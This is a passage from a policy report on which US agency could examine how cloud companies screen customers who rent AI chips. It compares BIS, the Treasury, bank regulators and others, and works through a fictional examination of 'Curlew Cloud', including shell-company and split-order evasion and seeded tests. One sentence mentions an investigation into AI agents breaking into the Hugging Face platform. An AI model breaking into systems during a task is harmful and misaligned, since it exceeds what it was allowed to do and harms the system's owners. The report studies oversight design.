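| Data-center control of November 2026 | In force, open for comments | License | The conditions of any license granted, and records that bear on a suspected breach |
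| License requirement for five countries | In force, open for comments | License | Exporters' reports on US-headquartered buyers |
| Remote Access Security Act | Not law | Power to require licenses | Nothing yet |

The license conditions give examiners the most to check, but they cover only companies that applied for a license. A data center operator that tells BIS about a large Chinese customer may have to accept reporting and inspections. An operator that never checks who owns its customers won't know it needs a license, and BIS may not know to visit it. Unregistered crypto exchanges escaped examination in the same way. BIS could find some of these operators through chip sellers' records of large purchases, but it would still need the power and staff to examine the customer files of companies it didn't suspect of anything.

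## Which agency could examine cloud companies

No US agency has the job of regularly visiting cloud companies to check how they screen customers who rent AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) comes closest. But the Treasury has far more experience with screening programs, and bank examiners already visit some cloud companies for another purpose.

### What the job requires

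A good examiner of compute providers would have:

- the legal power to enter a company and copy its records without suspecting it of anything
- enough technical skill to tell whether the chips a customer rents fit the purpose it gave
- enough staff to visit large providers often and small ones sometimes
- access to intelligence, because a provider's files may not reveal that a new company in Singapore is a front for someone else
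- no duty to promote the industry it examines
- the ability to keep secrets, since a list of who rents which chips would interest both competitors and foreign spies

The staff could be small. If five examiners spent eight weeks a year at each of the 20 largest providers, and two examiners spent two weeks at each of 150 smaller ones every three years, the work would take 1,000 examiner-weeks a year, or about 22 full-time examiners, not counting managers and lawyers. The IRS had far more people for its BSA program, but it also had more than 160,000 money services businesses to reach.

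Giving an agency the legal power to examine cloud companies is harder. In 1950 the Supreme Court allowed agencies to demand a company's records to make sure it was obeying the law. But in 2015 the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because a hotel that refused had no chance to put its case to a neutral official before facing a penalty. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing. Nobody needs a license to rent out computers, so cloud companies would probably get the same protection as hotels. An examiner could still demand their customer files without suspecting a violation, as long as the companies could challenge the demand first.

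### BIS can demand records but makes no regular visits

The US Code's *Enforcement* (2019) lets the Commerce Secretary "require, inspect, and obtain books, records" from anyone subject to the export control law. A company that ignores a subpoena under that law can end up in contempt of court. BIS's *Producing and inspecting records* lets officials inspect and copy the records that export rules require a US company to keep, though they ask for voluntary cooperation first.

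BIS can do all of this without suspecting a violation, but only if the company has duties under the export rules. A cloud company that rents out chips in Texas and exports nothing may have few records that BIS can demand.

BIS has no examination cycle because Congress never asked for one. Unlike banking law, the export law only encourages the Commerce Secretary to publish advice for companies that set up compliance programs "on a voluntary basis." BIS also regulates a wide variety of exporters, from chipmakers to machine shops, and could not visit them all.

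BIS makes end-use checks instead, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as promised. BIS made about 1,500 of these checks in fiscal year 2023. They work well for a machine tool, but a forbidden customer in Shanghai can remotely use chips that are in the right building in Malaysia.

BIS had between 500 and 600 employees in 2024, and one officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia. Congress has since increased BIS's budget. Twenty-two examiners would be about 4 percent of its 2024 staff, so BIS might find it harder to recruit the right people than to pay them. Its engineers understand chips, but few of its staff have reviewed a company's customer files the way a bank examiner does.

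BIS has some experience with inspections because it manages international inspectors' visits to American chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Inspection of records*, a company must let BIS copy any relevant record on request and, if necessary, provide staff who can find it. Plants must also tell BIS within 90 days what an inspection cost them, according to CustomsMobile's *Report of inspection-related costs*. Compute regulators could copy that requirement at little expense, and the reports would give them better evidence about the burden of examinations than the banks' own surveys do.

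The greatest advantage of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is its control over the supply of chips, which lets it put pressure on foreign data centers that no other candidate could match. Many of the data centers that worry the government are abroad, where US examiners can't enter at will, but BIS can make a visit a condition of receiving chips. In its November 2026 rule, BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements.

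### The Treasury wrote the rule, but Commerce had to issue it

In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President. Agencies rarely credit another department so explicitly for their own rules.

The Treasury and Commerce departments had just quarreled in public over Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all wanted to restrict the company but that only Commerce could do it (Rogelberg 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

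Commerce and the Justice Department responded with a timeline, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case.

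Bessent was defending the Treasury's record, but a criminal investigation can be a good reason to wait, since a public restriction warns the suspects. President Trump instead suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. An examiner inside Commerce could therefore find a serious problem, and the department could still delay action for diplomatic reasons.

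The Treasury might not be much freer from that pressure, because Bessent led trade talks with China in 2025. But it has less of a duty to promote technology companies than BIS, which affirmed the government's commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" when it announced the November rule.

FinCEN knows more than any other federal body about writing screening rules, and the Treasury has its own intelligence office, which Commerce lacks. The Treasury also has some experience with computing, since its rules on American investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2025, prohibit certain deals based on how much computing is needed to train a model.

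But FinCEN leaves most examinations to other agencies. It had a budget of $229 million and 350 staff, according to 2024 federal budget figures cited in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). FinCEN usually has the IRS examine firms that have no federal supervisor. If it did the same with cloud companies, they would go to an agency that struggled for years to examine crypto exchanges.

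### Bank examiners already visit cloud companies

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, a bank's regulator may examine work that an outside company does for the bank as if the bank did the work itself. The bank must notify the regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or starting the service. Congress had in mind firms that sorted checks and kept accounts, but regulators now use the act to examine large technology suppliers.

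In April 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia to review its cloud business, the Wall Street Journal reported. Amazon reportedly let them read some documents on its own laptops but not take anything away. The same year, a hacker stole Capital One's data on about 100 million Americans from Amazon's cloud. The OCC fined the bank $80 million for failing to manage the risks of moving its systems to the cloud, but did not fine Amazon.

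These examiners check whether a bank's data is safe and whether its systems will keep running. They may ask how a cloud company keeps one customer's data separate from another's. But when the same company rents chips to a Chinese AI developer, it is not performing a service for a bank, so the act gives examiners no basis for judging how it screened the developer. Some cloud companies that specialize in AI chips may have no bank customers.

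In November 2025, European regulators designated 19 technology companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical suppliers to finance and placed them under direct EU oversight. This oversight has the same gap, because it is concerned with whether the companies' systems will keep working, not with who else rents them.

Bank examiners have shown that outsiders can review a cloud company without reading every customer's data, and they could help train a new examiner. But they would be a strange choice to judge whether a customer is training a dangerous AI model.

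### The standards center, the states and an industry body

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for security risks. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of Commerce, and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its staff could tell whether a customer's account of a training project makes technical sense. But companies cooperate with it by agreement, and Commerce calls it industry's main point of contact in government. If CAISI began examining companies and reporting them for violations, they might stop volunteering information about their models. CAISI would be more useful as a technical adviser to the examiner.

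New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates an AI oversight office within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which examined Coinbase. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to companies that develop the most capable models. It does not require cloud companies to screen their customers, so the new office will not examine how they do it.

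DFS has examiners and long experience supervising companies that operate nationally. But a state could violate the Constitution by singling out Chinese customers. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. A state could more safely require providers to identify all large customers, but it would have little access to the intelligence needed to recognize a front company.

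An industry body modeled on FINRA could notice when one customer splits an order among several providers. But its members would be reluctant to show their customer lists to a body that their competitors help run.

### Europe's supervisor for a few dozen firms

The European Union used to leave money-laundering supervision to its member states. In July 2025 a new Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in Frankfurt. From 2028 it will directly supervise up to 40 high-risk banks and other financial firms that operate in at least six EU countries. Teams of its staff and national supervisors will examine these firms, and national agencies will continue to supervise the rest.

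This design would suit compute providers, since a few companies own most of the chips. One federal team could examine the largest providers and still be small enough to staff with experts. The European authority has not yet examined any of its selected firms, so nobody knows how well the design works.

Size would also be a poor guide on its own. A new company renting out 1,000 H100s would be tiny compared with Amazon, but it could exceed BIS's threshold of about 758 H100s by serving a single forbidden customer. An American version should therefore reserve some visits for small providers chosen at random or from intelligence.

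### Two early proposals for a unit in Commerce

Two AI policy papers addressed this question before the current rules existed. Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department that would write and enforce the screening rules for compute providers, with help from BIS, FinCEN and the standards institute. A provider would track each customer's total computing use and identify the customer before that total crossed a threshold, with warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Counting total use would catch a customer who rents a modest number of chips for a long time, whom BIS's speed-based threshold misses.

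They expected the government to struggle to tell whether a provider was doing its job, because the provider would know much more about computing than the regulator. They suggested spot checks, rewards for employees who report violations, and "non-trivial penalties" for deliberate breaches. The unit could also order a provider to stop serving a customer. They wanted the government to bring in outside researchers to keep the industry from dominating its regulator.

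*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went further, proposing that providers keep records, verify some facts about what customers do with the chips, and cut off customers who break the rules. Providers would also face spot checks, and the government might license them as it licenses operators of critical infrastructure.

Examiners could check much of this without opening a customer's files. Heim and colleagues explain that billing records, network traffic and power use can help distinguish training a large model from ordinary use. But a customer could disguise those patterns, and a provider usually cannot tell what data a model was trained on without access to the customer's code and data.

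The paper is most persuasive on providers that develop AI themselves, such as Google, or have close financial ties to a developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. Ordinary screening achieves little in these cases because the provider already knows who the customer is. Both companies also profit from fast progress, so they have a reason to agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues recommended extra outside scrutiny and rules to keep the two sides independent.

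Much has changed since these papers appeared:

- The government has not created the proposed unit or licensed providers as such.
- President Biden's AI order, on which the 2024 paper built, is gone. It would have given the government a list of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s working at 8-bit speed.
- Egan and Heim hoped that federal reporting of company owners would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. FinCEN has since exempted US companies from that reporting.
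- Senators proposed rewards for tips about smuggled chips in 2025.

Commerce also has greater drawbacks than the proposals suggest. Heim and colleagues saw an advantage in having one department weigh both the industry's opportunities and its risks. But Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the commission was both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. The dispute over Megaspeed raises the same concern about AI chips. A unit in Commerce should at least be able to send its findings to the Treasury and Congress without the Commerce Secretary's approval.

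### The candidates side by side

| Candidate | Records without suspicion | Skill | Staff | Intelligence | Free of promotion duty | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Yes, under export rules | Strong on chips, weak on screening | 500–600 in 2024, mostly busy with other work | Good | No | Strong legal protection |
| Treasury and FinCEN | Not for cloud companies | Strong on screening, some on computing | About 350 at FinCEN, few of them examiners | Best | Mostly | Strong, but with a serious leak |
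| Bank agencies | Only for services to banks | Strong on security, weak on AI | Thousands, mostly needed for banks | Limited | Yes | Long practice, but with a serious breach |
| CAISI | No | Strong on AI, weak on screening | Small | Some | No | Handles unreleased models |
| New unit in Commerce | Whatever Congress grants | Could recruit for both | None yet | Could be good | No, unless insulated | Untested |
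| Industry body | Yes, if membership is compulsory | Probably strong | Depends on fees | Weak | Doubtful | Members are competitors |
| State regulator | Only under state law | Strong on screening in New York | Small for AI | Weak | Mostly | Long practice with banks |

None of the candidate agencies is clearly better at keeping information secret. A FinCEN employee leaked thousands of suspicious activity reports to a journalist, and newspapers around the world published stories based on them in 2020. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud service and read the Commerce Secretary's email. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that hackers had been reading its officials' emails. Whichever agency examines cloud companies should copy as little information as possible and leave the rest on the provider's premises.

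BIS is the best starting point, mainly because of its power over records and its influence abroad. It can learn to review customer files more easily than FinCEN or the bank agencies could acquire its power over the chip supply, so it should borrow examiners from them.

### What Congress would have to pass

| Option | What it could do now | What it would need from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Review exporters and data centers that have export duties | Money for examiners, and a duty on providers to run screening programs, including for chips in the United States |
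| Treasury and FinCEN | Advise BIS and share intelligence | A law that brings compute providers under the BSA or a similar act, and names an examiner |
| Bank agencies | Examine services to banks | A broader Bank Service Company Act |
| CAISI | Test models and advise | Power to demand records and impose penalties |
| New unit in Commerce | Coordinate existing work | Its own powers and budget |
| Industry body | Set voluntary standards | Compulsory membership, fees and a government overseer |
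| States | Pass their own laws on identifying customers | Nothing, unless Congress blocks them |

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS part of what it needs by extending its authority to cloud services. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* expects that implementing the act would require more customer checks. BIS might impose those checks by rule, but an examiner would have a stronger legal basis if Congress required the programs and the visits in the act itself.

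Executive orders could fill some of the gap. Egan and Heim thought Commerce could begin under President Trump's 2021 order on foreign cloud customers. But that order relies on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, and Heim and colleagues warned that a permanent state of emergency could look like overreach. They also found that the government's powers over domestic industry are not enough for a system of continuous checks, so a program that covers American customers would probably need a new law.

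### The case for no examiner

Congress could also decide that no agency should examine cloud companies. BIS can already investigate a suspicious data center, and it could use the money for 22 examiners to hire investigators instead. A company that expects a penalty as large as Seagate's $300 million has a good reason to screen its customers even if no examiner visits.

Examining cloud companies would also have drawbacks. Examiners would collect secrets that hackers want, and customers who worry about privacy might move to providers in other countries. The banking record doesn't show how much examinations reduce crime. Examiners who understand screening better than computing might also give cloud companies credit just for keeping orderly records.

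This case is strong while the law contains only a licensing duty, because an examiner sent now would produce paperwork with no standard to measure it against. It becomes much weaker if Congress requires screening programs. Investigators depend on a tip or a visible sign of trouble, and a provider that never asks who its customers are may produce neither. Employees can't claim a reward for reporting a forbidden customer if nobody at the company knows the customer is forbidden.

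Spot checks would be a reasonable compromise. If an agency picked 8 of 40 providers at random each year, each provider would have a 20 percent chance of a visit in any one year and about a 67 percent chance of at least one visit in five years. The agency would need only a fifth of the staff required to visit all 40 annually, and no provider could rule out a visit in any given year.

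## A worked examination of a compute provider

Suppose Congress passes a law close to the scheme Egan and Heim proposed. Every US cloud company must run a written program to screen customers that can use 300 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, at once. The company must find out who owns each of these customers, record what they want the chips for, watch for changes and report suspicions to BIS. BIS examines the programs with staff borrowed from the bank agencies. The export rule of November 2026 still applies, so a data center abroad also needs a license to supply a Chinese company with more than about 758 H100s.

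Curlew Cloud is an invented company with data centers in Texas and Malaysia. It has 500 customers above the law's threshold. Of these, 440 rent directly from Curlew, and 60 rent through six resellers, which buy computing power in bulk and rent it out. Five examiners have eight weeks to judge Curlew's program.

### How customers hide

Journalists have documented a few disguised rentals. The Chinese company Alibaba uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company, which is controlled by a Cayman Islands company that Alibaba ultimately owns. Someone who checked only the shell's address would see a local customer. The arrangement was legal when Bloomberg reported it in the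 summer of 2026, so a customer may hide its name just to avoid attention.

The ownership of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, is also hard to trace. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found a web of owners who may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed began as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming company, but Nvidia denies that Megaspeed has Chinese ties.

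Some customers don't need a shell company to get access to advanced chips. Tencent used Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company, Datasection, without breaking the rules at the time, according to OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025).

People who buy chips illegally use tricks that people renting compute could copy. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a broker who had a Chinese appliance maker set up a Malaysian shell company to hide its parent. An American address is also weak evidence that a customer is legitimate. According to The Wire China, federal investigators allege that a Texas businessman used a Houston shell company to buy thousands of Nvidia chips for a smuggling scheme.

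A Chinese owner is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists Ant Group as a significant customer for AI models on Microsoft's cloud and quotes a news report that names Tencent and Meituan as well. Curlew has to find out who owns a customer before it can tell whether the law forbids the deal.

There is little public evidence on how well cloud companies do this now, and nobody appears to have published a test of how often their checks fail. Edgevana, which sells computing power, describes its customer form in *Export-compliance KYC*. The form takes about 15 minutes and asks for company details, the intended use and anyone who owns 25 percent or more. Edgevana then reviews the answers. A Chinese company could hold 24 percent of a customer and have four friendly companies hold 19 percent each, and the form would list no owner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026),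 in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, write that chip exporters mostly just collect documents, though some also check them against local business registries.

### What Curlew knows that a bank does not, and the reverse

Curlew has few customers, and each pays a lot. At $2 per chip per hour, a customer renting 300 H100s pays about $5.3 million a year. Curlew can therefore afford to investigate every large customer as thoroughly as banks investigate their riskiest ones. Heim and colleagues note that such an investigation can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners.

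Curlew also measures how much computing each customer uses. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that ordinary billing already lets a provider monitor and control this use. A customer can lie about its name or address, but Heim and colleagues consider it difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the provider's record of how many chips it rented and for how long.

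The provider knows much less about what the chips are doing. Curlew can see that 400 chips ran at full power for a month but not what the job was for, whereas a bank can at least see who receives a payment. In one set of experiments, software that guessed the type of job from technical records identified AI jobs with 95 percent accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that real data centers are more varied. If Curlew ran 10,000 large jobs a year, a 5 percent error rate would mean 500 wrong labels. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that accuracy falls when a customer spreads its training across several providers.

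Some chips, including the H100, also support confidential computing, which shields a customer's code and data while a job runs so that even the cloud company can't read them. Customers have good reasons to want this, such as protecting medical records. It might eventually let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing anything else, but the method was still unproven in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) expresses doubt that monitoring the content of jobs on rented hardware would be legally or commercially viable at the scale required. Curlew's examiners therefore don't ask for such monitoring.

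Police at least search the reports that banks file, but no police force routinely investigates what customers do with rented chips. Curlew may therefore never learn whether it was right to refuse a customer.

The examination also covers only customers who rent large amounts of hardware. Many more people use finished AI models through small automated requests, which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as much harder to screen.

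### The request letter and the risk profile

As at a bank, the examiners begin with a letter asking for the written program, the latest audit and similar records. They add four items that a bank's letter would not include:

- invoices for every customer that rented 200 or more H100s, including those below the threshold
- contracts with resellers, and the names of the resellers' clients
- a list of customers in which Curlew or its main shareholders own a stake
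- a list of customers that use confidential computing

The examiners ask for invoices because Curlew decides which customers go on its list of 500. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an audit of customer checks is weak if it relies on the company to report who crossed the threshold, since a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can leave customers out.

Curlew can challenge the letter in court but can't negotiate the questions, and its examiners can ask more if the answers turn up something odd. Outside reviews of AI companies have been much more limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of OpenAI agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from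 their report.

Next, the examiners read Curlew's risk assessment, as they would at a bank. Curlew rates customers mainly by whether they will pay their bills. A front company with a rich foreign owner pays on time, so Curlew gives it the best rating. The examiners write a new profile that gives more weight to customers with no known product, customers whose bills someone else pays, resellers, and clusters in Malaysia. BIS does not yet have an equivalent of FinCEN's database of past reports, so it supplies intelligence about front companies instead.

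### Reading all 500 files

At Tern River Bank, the examiner picked 40 customers. The arithmetic is different at Curlew. Suppose five of the 500 customers are hiding a forbidden owner or purpose. Curlew's checks catch 80 percent of bad customers and wrongly flag 1 percent of honest ones, the same rates as in the earlier example of a bank with a million customers:

| | Customers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
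| Bad | 5 | 4 |
| Honest | 495 | about 5 |
| Total | 500 | about 9 |

Nearly half of the customers flagged at Curlew are bad, compared with one in 126 at the bank. This is because bad customers are a hundred times more common in this example, not because the checks are better. Nobody knows how common they really are. If Curlew had only one bad customer, about one flag in seven would be right, which is still easy to manage.

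Curlew can also flag a much larger share of its customers than a bank can. If it flagged 10 percent of honest customers to catch all five bad ones, it would have about 55 cases. At 20 hours each, these would take 1,100 hours, less than a year's work for one analyst. At the same rate, the bank would have had about 100,000 false alarms.

Random sampling works badly because a sample of 40 files would have only a 34 percent chance of including any of the five bad customers, and about an 8 percent chance of including the one that Curlew's checks missed. The examiners have 1,600 working hours in total, so they spend one hour on each of the 500 files. They then spend ten hours each on 60 customers, which include everyone Curlew flagged, the resellers' largest clients and some chosen at random. For these 60, they trace the owners through company registries instead of relying on Curlew's copies. That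 leaves 500 hours for everything else.

In an hour, examiners can notice a missing owner or an unexplained payer but not a good forgery. They also can't determine Curlew's catch rate by reading every file, because five bad customers are too few to measure it. If the true rate were 80 percent, Curlew would catch all five about a third of the time and three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

### Checking the meter

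The examiners compare Curlew's customer files with its invoices, much as bank examiners check currency reports against cash records. They find a customer with two accounts, one for 180 H100s and one for 160, with the same office address and payment card. Together the accounts exceed the threshold of 300, but Curlew's software applies the threshold to each account instead of each customer. A bank must add up one person's cash deposits in a day because each deposit can likewise fall below the reporting threshold when the total exceeds it.

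The examiners also estimate how much work the chips did. Avellar and Grunewald suggest multiplying the chip's top speed by the share of it the customer used, the time in seconds and the number of chips. Take a customer that ran 400 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed:

*1,979 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds × 400 chips ≈ 8 × 10^23 operations*

That is 288,000 chip-hours, about a tenth of what DeepSeek reported for training V3. If the customer said it was testing software for warehouse robots, Curlew should have asked why it needed so much. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing a customer's computing use with its stated business as a weak check on its own, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a front company in a business that plausibly needs a lot of computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also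 includes reviews of computing logs in its plan for making it possible to halt very large training runs.

At Curlew's Malaysian data center, the examiners choose the servers themselves and watch them run. This check has no equivalent in banking, but it is needed because inspectors can be shown fake servers. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors charged a founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China, and that he pleaded not guilty. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

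### Findings and remedy

The examiners sort their findings into isolated lapses and systemic problems, as bank examiners do. Eleven files lack a copy of a director's passport, but this is an isolated lapse because Curlew had confirmed the directors' identities in other ways. Curlew has only a company name for 22 of the 60 customers who came through resellers. This is a systemic problem because it leaves over a third of that sales channel unscreened. The software that counts accounts is also a systemic problem, even though the examiners found only one customer who benefited.

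The last finding concerns Dunlin Robotics, a new Singapore company that rents 900 H100s in Malaysia. A Hong Kong company pays Dunlin's bills, and nobody at Curlew asked why. Curlew's examiners are stricter than bank examiners about a single poor decision, because one missed customer of this size could do most of the harm the law is meant to prevent. They conclude that Curlew should have asked about the payments, but not that Dunlin has done anything wrong.

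Like TD Bank's order, the remedy requires a written plan and later checks that the corrections work. The deadlines are shorter, because a customer can finish training a model within months. Curlew gets 30 days to question Dunlin and 60 days to identify the resellers' clients.

Curlew may not sign new customers through resellers until it has identified the 22 clients. This restriction borrows the idea of TD's asset cap but limits only the part of the business that failed. The examiners don't make Curlew cut off the clients immediately, since most are probably honest and some may be running services that people depend on.

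Curlew must also recheck customers who left in the past two years, much as a bank does in a lookback. The benefit is smaller, because a former customer may already have copied its finished model elsewhere.

### Sending in a false customer

Since nobody tells Curlew or BIS which customers were bad, seeded tests matter more here than in banking. GAO has run similar tests on sellers of dangerous goods. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators invented three companies, rented empty offices and applied for licenses to hold radioactive material in amounts just below the threshold for stricter rules. Officials who visited two of the offices refused the licenses. In the third case, the official accepted the company's assurances and granted the license. GAO altered that license and placed orders with two sellers, which could have supplied double the authorized amount, according to White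 (2016), a physicist at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

GAO tried split orders again, using forged licenses, for its 2022 report *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*. The NRC says GAO set up five shell companies with websites. Two sellers shipped the material, which GAO refused at delivery. A third order failed because someone spotted the forgery.

BIS could adapt these methods to test Curlew:

| Test | Disguise | Clue that Curlew could find | Where the tester stops |
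|---|---|---|---|
| Shell company | A new Singapore firm orders 800 H100s | Another company pays the deposit, and registries show a foreign owner two levels up | Before Curlew turns on access |
| Split order | Three related firms order 290 H100s each, from Curlew and two competitors | Each order is just under 300, and the firms share a director | Before any of them signs |
| Hidden client | A test client orders 400 H100s through a Curlew reseller | The client's stated owner does not match the company registry | Before the reseller grants access |

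Curlew passes if it asks about the clue or refuses the customer in time. Each clue must be something a careful analyst could find, or a failure would prove nothing. The split order mostly tests the government, because Curlew sees only one of the three orders.

A private consultant could not safely run these tests. Forging a passport or lying to a company registry is a crime in many countries, so Congress would have to authorize BIS to do it, and BIS would need the consent of governments such as Singapore's. For GAO's *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), investigators used a front company to buy sensitive equipment in the United States, but they exported only dummy versions and coordinated with foreign police. BIS should likewise invent the hidden owner rather than name a real company, and it could never let a forbidden customer use the chips, even briefly. GAO abandoned a test of customs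 officers in its 2022 investigation because of safety and security concerns.

The tests would also be slow and few. Curlew's sales staff would expect to meet a customer that spends millions, and they might reject a company with no history on credit grounds, without checking its owners. GAO's 2022 investigation took more than three years, including a ten-month break during the pandemic. If Curlew signs 60 large customers a year, 30 false applicants would make up a third of the total, and the staff would soon notice. Three tests at each of the 20 largest providers would be more realistic. Those 60 results could give a fair picture of the industry, but Curlew's three would reveal little about its own catch rate.

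BIS could supplement them with a cheaper exercise. It could give Curlew's analysts a paper file modeled on Alibaba's shell companies, with the names changed, and see whether they find the real owner. The analysts would know it was a test, so the result would measure their skill but not how careful they are on an ordinary day.

### When a foreign parent appears after signing

When Curlew questions Dunlin, it learns that a company in Shenzhen owns both Dunlin and the Hong Kong payer. Curlew now knows that a Malaysian data center is supplying a Chinese company with more than 758 H100s. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) warns that proceeding with a transaction known to break US export controls is a violation. Curlew must stop the service or reduce it below the limit until it has a license.

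Whether Curlew screened Dunlin badly depends on when the Shenzhen company bought Dunlin. If a registry already showed the owner on the day Curlew signed, the examiners would cite Curlew for missing it. If the purchase came two months later, they would ask how often Curlew rechecks its customers and how quickly it acted. Such changes can be easy to miss. The Chinese server maker Inspur changed its American subsidiary's name to Aivres after the United States blacklisted the parent in 2023, according to OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026). Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reports that Aivres later exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, and that the servers' ultimate users included ByteDance and Alibaba.

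The examination handles this case well, as long as the law requires regular rechecks and Curlew's contracts let it suspend a customer whose ownership changes. Without that contract term, Curlew might have to choose between breaking the law and facing a lawsuit.

### Just under the threshold at three providers

Another customer rents 290 H100s from Curlew and 290 from each of two competitors. The 870 chips would exceed the export threshold if one foreign data center supplied them all. Curlew has no file on this customer because 290 chips is below the 300-chip threshold for opening one.

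The examiners can find the account because they asked in their letter for invoices for 200 chips or more, just as bank examiners look at cash transactions of $7,000 or more. But they can't see the competitors' invoices, and an order for 290 chips may be innocent. Curlew could ask customers in this range whether they rent elsewhere. Some would lie, though a written lie would give the government something to prosecute.

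Heim and colleagues argue that a high threshold makes splitting impractical. A new generation of AI models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to divide its work among more than ten providers. This argument is good when applied to the most advanced models, but it doesn't hold for a threshold of 300 chips, because a customer that wants 870 needs only three providers. Slow connections between the providers would hamper a single large training run, but the customer could still run separate experiments at each.

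Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information as banks do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues warn that this could reveal trade secrets and raise antitrust problems. BIS could avoid some of these problems by collecting the lists itself and matching them twice a year, but a customer that used a different shell company at each provider might still get through. Examining Curlew alone can't solve this case, however good its program is.

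### When the customer is an affiliate

Curlew owns 30 percent of Wren AI, a fictional developer that rents 20,000 H100s. Wren might let a hidden partner use its chips, or Curlew might understate Wren's use. Checking Wren's identity does nothing to address either risk.

US law already limits a bank's dealings with its affiliates, and Curlew's examiners treat Wren with similar caution. They don't rely on Curlew's review of Wren, even if it is well documented. They compare the invoices with power and network records, since Curlew could give Wren computing without billing for it. They also ask who approved any exception and whether that person owns shares in Wren. BIS could go further and appoint an outside reviewer for affiliated customers, paid from a common pool as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

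These steps would make it harder to hide how much computing Wren uses, but they would reveal little about what Wren does with it. If Curlew bought the rest of Wren and merged the two companies, there might no longer even be a contract or invoices between them. BIS would then have no customer to screen, and the government would need rules for Wren as a developer instead.
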